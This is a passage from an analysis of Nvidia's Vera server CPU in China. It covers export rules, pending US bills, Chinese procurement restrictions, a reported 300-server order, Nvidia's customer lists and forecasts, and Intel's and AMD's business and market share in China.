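The indirect effect could be larger. A Chinese company that runs its models on rented Nvidia GPUs in Malaysia has a reason to run its sandboxes on Vera CPUs next to them. If it loses access to the GPUs, it may move both the models and the sandboxes back to China and run the models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia would then have to compete with Huawei to supply the CPUs for the sandboxes too.

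The November rule could also hurt Vera's Chinese competitors. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and the rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the designer has no US approval. The changes depend on where the designer or its parent company is based, so a Chinese firm might find it harder to have a CPU made abroad, even if the chip's actual score were as low as Vera's.

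### Bills before Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The bill would give the Commerce Department clearer legal authority to control remote access to restricted technology. That authority matters for the November rule because the department had argued for years that such access was not an export. The bill would not by itself require a license for Vera. It could help the department extend the controls to other computers later, but the department would still have to write a rule covering them.

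Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require sellers to build location verification into advanced AI chips before exporting them. The version introduced in 2025 used the same export categories as the existing AI chip rule, so a CPU below that rule's thresholds would be exempt, whether it came from Nvidia, Intel or AMD.

The greater risk for Vera is that Congress or the Commerce Department changes the categories. TPP measures how fast a chip multiplies numbers, which is a poor guide to how useful a CPU is for AI agents. If American officials decided that sandboxes matter to Chinese AI, they would need a different measure to restrict CPUs, such as memory bandwidth or the number of cores. Such a rule would almost certainly affect Xeon and EPYC chips too. That would disrupt a much larger existing trade than Nvidia's, so Intel and AMD would have strong reasons to oppose it.

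### Chinese government offices

The clearest Chinese restriction is a server purchasing standard that the Ministry of Finance and the industry ministry issued in December 2023. Government and Communist Party offices at township level and above must require that a server's CPU and operating system have been assessed as "safe and reliable". The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center publishes the results.

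Its first list, also from December 2023, contained 18 processors, all by Chinese designers. The assessment covers both the product and its developer, including the developer's control over the core technology and ability to keep developing it. The instruction set does not decide the result. Hygon's and Zhaoxin's x86 chips are eligible, and Zhaoxin's KH-50000 passed in September 2026, but Intel's and AMD's x86 chips were not on the first list. Vera has little chance of passing under these criteria, even though it uses the same instruction set as Huawei's Kunpeng.

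Price rules also favor Chinese products in wider government purchasing. Since January 1, 2026, buyers have had to deduct 20% from the price of a qualifying domestic product when comparing it with a foreign one. If a domestic system costs 12 million yuan and a foreign one costs 10 million, the buyer counts the domestic price as 9.6 million, which makes it the lower of the two. It is less clear how the deduction applies to a server that a Chinese factory assembles around a foreign CPU, because the government is setting the required share of domestic parts product by product.

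### State-owned companies and data centers

The evidence is weaker for the rest of the state sector, where much of the guidance is unpublished. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2024 that a 2022 directive, Document 79, required state-owned companies to replace foreign software in their business systems by 2027. The directive concerned software, but a company that replaces its operating system and databases is likely to choose new servers at the same time, often with domestic CPUs.

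In April 2024 the same newspaper reported that officials had given the largest telecom operators a more direct instruction, to phase out foreign processors from the core of their networks by 2027. Intel and AMD had the most to lose because they already supplied these networks. For Nvidia, the instruction mostly removes potential customers who have a lot of experience with Arm servers.

In November 2025, Reuters reported Chinese guidance that new state-funded data centers should use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The reported guidance covered AI accelerators, so it doesn't appear to ban Xeon, EPYC or Vera. It still makes Vera a less likely choice, because Huawei and Hygon sell their accelerators together with their own CPUs.

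The rules and reports differ in force and in what they cover:

| Buyer | Measure | Evidence | Effect on foreign CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and party offices | Server purchasing standard, 2023 | Published, binding | Only assessed CPUs; first list was all Chinese |
| State-owned companies | Replace foreign software by 2027 | Press report | Indirect |
| Large telecom operators | Phase out foreign CPUs by 2027 | Press report | Direct |
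| State-funded data centers | Domestic AI chips only | Press report | Indirect |
| Private cloud companies | Import approval for the H200 | Press reports | None known |

Each measure that affects CPUs applies to Intel and AMD as much as to Nvidia. The deadlines could hurt Intel and AMD more, because they have existing sales in China to lose. Vera has none, but it arrives when a large part of the market is closing to all three companies.

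### Private cloud companies

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are private companies, and there seems to be no public order that prevents them from buying foreign CPUs for their own services. In mid-2026, Chinese customers were signing supply contracts with Intel and AMD for about a year ahead, which suggests they did not expect an immediate ban.

A cloud company that sells computing to a ministry or a state-owned bank has to meet that customer's requirements, which may mean running separate servers with domestic chips. It could then use Vera only for its own apps and for private customers.

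Chinese law also lets the internet regulator review technology purchases by operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies. After a review in 2023, the regulator told these operators to stop buying products from the American memory maker Micron. In October 2024 a Chinese cybersecurity association called for a similar review of Intel's products. This was an industry body's request, not an order, but it shows that CPUs could be targeted.

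Beijing has also pressured private companies without publishing a rule, as it did with the H200. Nvidia is probably more exposed to such pressure than AMD. Chinese officials have spent more than a year steering companies away from its GPUs, and in September 2025 the market regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. Officials could discourage purchases of Vera as part of a wider dispute with Nvidia while leaving Xeon and EPYC alone. Discouraging Vera would be less disruptive than discouraging Xeon or EPYC because Chinese data centers depend much more on those two chips.

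Nvidia still seemed to expect sales in China. When asked in May whether the company's CPU forecast included China, Jensen Huang answered, "I would think so," The Next Web reported. A Chinese cloud company that shares his confidence could reduce its risk by testing Vera abroad and keeping its software compatible with Kunpeng or Yitian.

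## What Chinese buyers have ordered and installed

The best evidence of Chinese demand for Vera is a June 2026 Reuters report, in which an unnamed source said a large Chinese cloud company planned to order more than 300 Vera servers. None of the companies Nvidia has since named as receiving or using the chip is Chinese, so it is unconfirmed whether any Chinese company has it. Intel and AMD earn billions of dollars a year in China, although state telecom companies have been moving to domestic CPUs.

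### The order plan of June 2026

Reuters relied on three people who declined to be named because the discussions were private. All three described Nvidia's sales pitch, but some of the other claims came from only one of them:

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Clients can place orders, and Vera could be available as soon as August | Three people |
| One major cloud company plans to order more than 300 servers with two Veras each | One person |
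| Chinese clients will first install Vera in their overseas data centers, for testing | One person |
| Software problems and work built around domestic AI chips could limit adoption | One person |

The sales pitch is well supported, since three people agreed on it and it fits Nvidia's public launch plans. The order plan is less certain. Even if a well-placed source knew what the company intended to buy, the company may have changed its mind, and no later report has confirmed that it went ahead.

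The source said the company would install the servers for testing and then decide whether to place "official orders", so it had not made a firm commitment by June 12. The 300 servers could be a trial batch that might lead to a larger purchase, or they could be the whole purchase, which the company would confirm only after testing some of them.

The lack of news since then is not surprising. If the servers arrived in August and the company tested them for three to six months, it would decide between November 2026 and February 2027. The servers may have arrived later than August, because most early Vera chips were going into large racks.

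Tom's Hardware suggested that Chinese companies chose overseas sites because American chips in domestic data centers would attract scrutiny from Beijing. That is plausible, but the companies may instead want Vera next to the Nvidia GPUs they rent abroad. Even a large order for servers in Singapore or Malaysia would not appear in China's import statistics or in estimates of its server market.

### Reports of a test already under way

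Some later coverage described the planned test as already under way. Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese cloud companies were "already testing" more than 300 Vera servers. The Chinese technology site 快科技 repeated this on June 14 in *抢Intel/AMD饭碗！NVIDIA通知中国客户* (2026) and added that at least one cloud company had settled on an initial purchase plan.

Both articles retold the Reuters report, in which one company planned to order the servers and test them later. 快科技 probably relied on Tom's Hardware, because it also repeated that site's view that Chinese customers were near the front of the queue. The 快科技 article is therefore not independent evidence of a test.

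The timing also makes a test in June unlikely. Nvidia delivered its first Vera chips in May, to Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Oracle, according to Channel Dive. For the test to have begun by mid-June, Nvidia would have had to send more than 600 chips to Chinese companies within about a month of those deliveries. At the time, it was still telling Chinese clients to expect Vera in August at the earliest.

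### The size of the order

An order of 300 servers with two Vera chips each would cost about $12 million for the 600 chips, at $20,000 per chip, the low end of the available estimate. That would be 0.06% of the $20 billion in CPU revenue that Nvidia forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2027.

The order is also small for a Chinese cloud company. The 600 chips have 52,800 cores and would fill little more than two of Nvidia's 256-chip racks. Huawei's cloud had 15 million Kunpeng cores in September 2025. Even if each Vera core does twice the work of a Kunpeng core, the order would equal about 0.7% of that capacity.

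The plan is large for a trial, though, which suggests that the company was seriously considering Vera for regular use. One or two servers are enough to check whether software runs on Vera. With 300, a company can also learn how often the machines fail and how well its systems spread work among them. If 1% of servers break down in a year, 300 servers should have about three failures in that time, while ten will probably have none.

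### Companies that Nvidia has named

Nvidia named two Chinese companies in March, one at the end of May and none in its later announcements about customers:

| Date in 2026 | Status | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| March 16 | Planning to deploy Vera | Alibaba, ByteDance and other cloud companies |
| May | Received the first chips | Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Oracle |
| May 31 | Planning to adopt Vera | ByteDance, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, CoreWeave, Oracle |
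| August 26 | Receiving shipments or due to that quarter | Oracle, SpaceXAI, Amazon |
| November 17 | Building with Vera | Amazon, CoreWeave, Meta, Nebius, Nscale, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceXAI, Verda |

The May 31 row comes from Nvidia's announcement in Taipei, the August row from its earnings call, and the November row from its results announcement, which TechPowerUp reproduced in *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*.

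ByteDance's absence from the November list doesn't show that it dropped its plans. Anthropic isn't on the list either, although it was among the first companies to receive Vera. Nvidia also has reasons not to advertise Chinese customers while Congress is debating tighter export controls, and those customers may not want Beijing's attention.

Alibaba was no longer on Nvidia's list by the end of May. It may have lost interest, preferred its own Arm chips or asked Nvidia not to name it. Even in March, Nvidia had said only that Alibaba was working with it to deploy Vera, and Reuters noted that Nvidia had not said whether customers could order the chip yet.

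These announcements are good evidence that a named company has some relationship with Nvidia, since Nvidia is unlikely to name a large customer without its consent. But they give no quantities, so they are weak evidence of sales.

The lists show that outside China, Amazon, Oracle and Meta were all using Vera or preparing to by November. Liang considered this kind of adoption essential. Nvidia has named no comparable Chinese customer since May.

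### Whether any chips have arrived

In her prepared remarks on the August call, Colette Kress reported small H200 shipments to customers based in China but mentioned no Vera shipments to them. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because she had no reason to mention a sale as small as the order in the Reuters report. That order would bring in about $12 million, and Nvidia's data center business earned $89 billion that quarter.

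A Chinese cloud company could provide better evidence by offering Vera servers for rent, publishing test results for its own programs or confirming a purchase. A server manufacturer could also provide it by naming a Chinese customer.

Chinese companies may be able to test Vera without buying it. Nvidia said in November that Vera CPUs were generally available on Oracle's cloud, so a company with an overseas account could probably rent a few, run its software on them and answer most questions about compatibility at little cost. It would learn less about power use, cooling and failures in its own data centers, which may be why one Chinese company wanted 300 servers.

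A shortage of CPUs could have delayed any deliveries. On Nvidia's November earnings call, Kress said that AI agents were creating far more demand for CPUs than the industry could meet, according to Eastmoney's translation. Eastmoney also reported in its summary of the call that Nvidia gives priority to customers whose data centers and financing are ready. A large Chinese cloud company with space in an overseas data center should meet both conditions, but it would still compete for chips with Amazon and Meta, which can place much larger orders.

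### What the $20 billion forecast covers

Nvidia's executives have differed on which CPUs the $20 billion forecast covers. On NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on May 20, Kress said the company had "visibility to nearly $20 billion in total CPU revenue this year". When an analyst asked whether this included Veras sold with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, Jensen Huang answered that it was for standalone CPUs. In August Kress again gave the figure for all of Nvidia's server CPUs.

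If Huang was right, Nvidia expected $20 billion from standalone Veras, equivalent to a million of them at $20,000 each. If Kress meant every CPU that Nvidia sells, the figure also includes Grace and perhaps the Veras in GPU racks, so revenue from standalone Veras could be far lower. Even if they brought in only $5 billion, the Chinese order would be 0.24% of that.

"Visibility" and "demand" are also weaker terms than revenue. They can include purchases that customers have only discussed and orders that Nvidia may not fill by January because supply is so short.

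Nvidia's November results included a $20 billion figure that is separate from its $20 billion CPU forecast. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports it as one quarter's revenue from the whole Vera Rubin platform. Most of it presumably came from GPUs and the racks around them, so it doesn't mean that Nvidia had already met its CPU forecast.

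In Eastmoney's abridged translation of the November call, Kress repeats her growth forecast for CPUs but gives no figure for sales so far. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much Nvidia has earned from standalone Veras worldwide, let alone in China.

### What Nvidia assumes about China

Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no data center computing revenue from China. Its accounts suggest that the forecast excludes Chinese sales of Vera as well as GPUs. In the quarter to April 2026, computing ($60 billion) and networking ($15 billion) made up all $75 billion of data center revenue, with no separate category for CPUs.

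Nvidia may still expect some sales in China despite this assumption. Its August forecast also assumed no computing revenue from China, but Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper GPUs there during the quarter. Kress had attributed the August assumption to geopolitical uncertainty. Nvidia seems to leave Chinese sales out of its forecasts because they are hard to predict, and to treat any it makes as extra revenue.

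Huang said in May that he thought Nvidia's $20 billion CPU forecast included some Chinese sales, but the company has not said how much. It is also unclear whether Nvidia counts a sale as Chinese revenue when a Chinese customer installs the server in Singapore.

On November 17 Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls, with independent directors and outside advisers. Its job includes closer contact with the US government. The committee could make Nvidia more cautious about Chinese orders, even for chips that don't need a license.

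### Intel's and AMD's revenue from China

Intel and AMD already have the Chinese business that Nvidia is trying to build. In its annual report for 2024, Intel reported about $15.5 billion in revenue from China, or 29% of its total. AMD reported about $6.2 billion from China and Hong Kong for the same year, or 24%. The planned Vera order would equal less than 0.1% of Intel's revenue from China that year.

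These totals are much larger than the two companies' server CPU sales in China because they include laptop and desktop processors. Intel's data center business had about $12.8 billion in revenue worldwide in 2024, less than the company's total revenue from China. At least $2.7 billion of the Chinese revenue must therefore have come from other products, and probably much more, since most of Intel's data center customers were outside China.

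Both companies also assign revenue to the place where they bill the customer. If a manufacturer in China buys Intel chips, builds them into laptops and exports them to Germany, Intel still counts the sale as Chinese. Annual reports reliably show how much the companies depend on customers in China, but not how many Xeon or EPYC chips Chinese data centers buy.

The figures also predate the 2026 price increases, which could have raised Intel's and AMD's revenue in China even if they didn't sell more chips.

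### Market share by units and by revenue

A company's share of the server CPU market depends on whether the estimate counts chips or revenue. In the first quarter of 2025, AMD had about 27% of worldwide shipments of x86 server CPUs but about 39% of the revenue, according to Mercury Research. AMD's average chip therefore sold for about 1.7 times as much as Intel's.

The gap between unit share and revenue share could be even wider for Vera. Suppose Chinese buyers purchase a million server CPUs in a year, including 10,000 Veras at $20,000 each, and the rest cost an average of $3,000. (The market size and the $3,000 average are made up.) Vera would have 1% of the market by units but 6.3% by revenue. Nvidia would have reason to advertise its revenue share, but its unit share would better indicate how many servers run on Vera.

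Neither unit share nor revenue share measures computing capacity well. A Vera does more work than a cheap 16-core chip, but each counts as one unit. Revenue rises when a shortage pushes up prices, even if buyers receive the same number of chips.

Estimates of China's market by instruction set can be misleading because they don't separate foreign chips from domestic ones. An estimate of x86 servers includes those with Hygon and Zhaoxin chips as well as Intel's and AMD's. Strong Vera sales in China would increase Arm's share, but so would more Kunpeng servers. Figures for the whole server market can also be misleading, because one server with eight GPUs can cost as much as dozens of ordinary ones.

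Intel is probably still the largest supplier by number of servers in use, because Xeon was long the standard choice and companies keep servers for several years. Intel's share of new purchases is likely lower, especially among state buyers.

### Server tenders by state telecom companies

Tenders are some of the clearest evidence on what those buyers want, since they state how many servers a company intends to buy and often which kind of CPU. China Telecom, one of the three large state operators, has sharply increased the share of domestic CPUs in its tenders:

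| Tender | Servers | With domestic CPUs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 56,000 | 11,000 | 20% |
| 2022–2023 | 200,000 | 53,000 | 27% |
| 2024–2025 | 156,000 | 105,000 | 67% |

The domestic CPUs in the 2020 tender were Huawei's Kunpeng and chips from Hygon. Between the two later tenders, the number of servers left for foreign CPUs fell from about 147,000 to about 51,000. Intel and AMD lost most of this business before Vera went on sale.

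Those 51,000 servers would still be a large opportunity for a new supplier, about 170 times the order in the Reuters report. But the remaining foreign purchases are likely to be for programs that China Telecom has not yet moved from Intel or AMD, which are the hardest to run on an Arm chip. Once China Telecom has moved a program to Arm, it can use Kunpeng, and doing so would also fit the reported instruction to phase out foreign CPUs.

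Tender figures usually give the expected quantity under an agreement that lasts a year or more, and the operator may end up buying fewer servers. They also omit most purchases by the private cloud companies that Nvidia hopes to win, because those companies negotiate most of their server deals directly with suppliers. Alibaba or ByteDance could buy thousands of Veras, or test the chip and decide against it, without publishing a tender.
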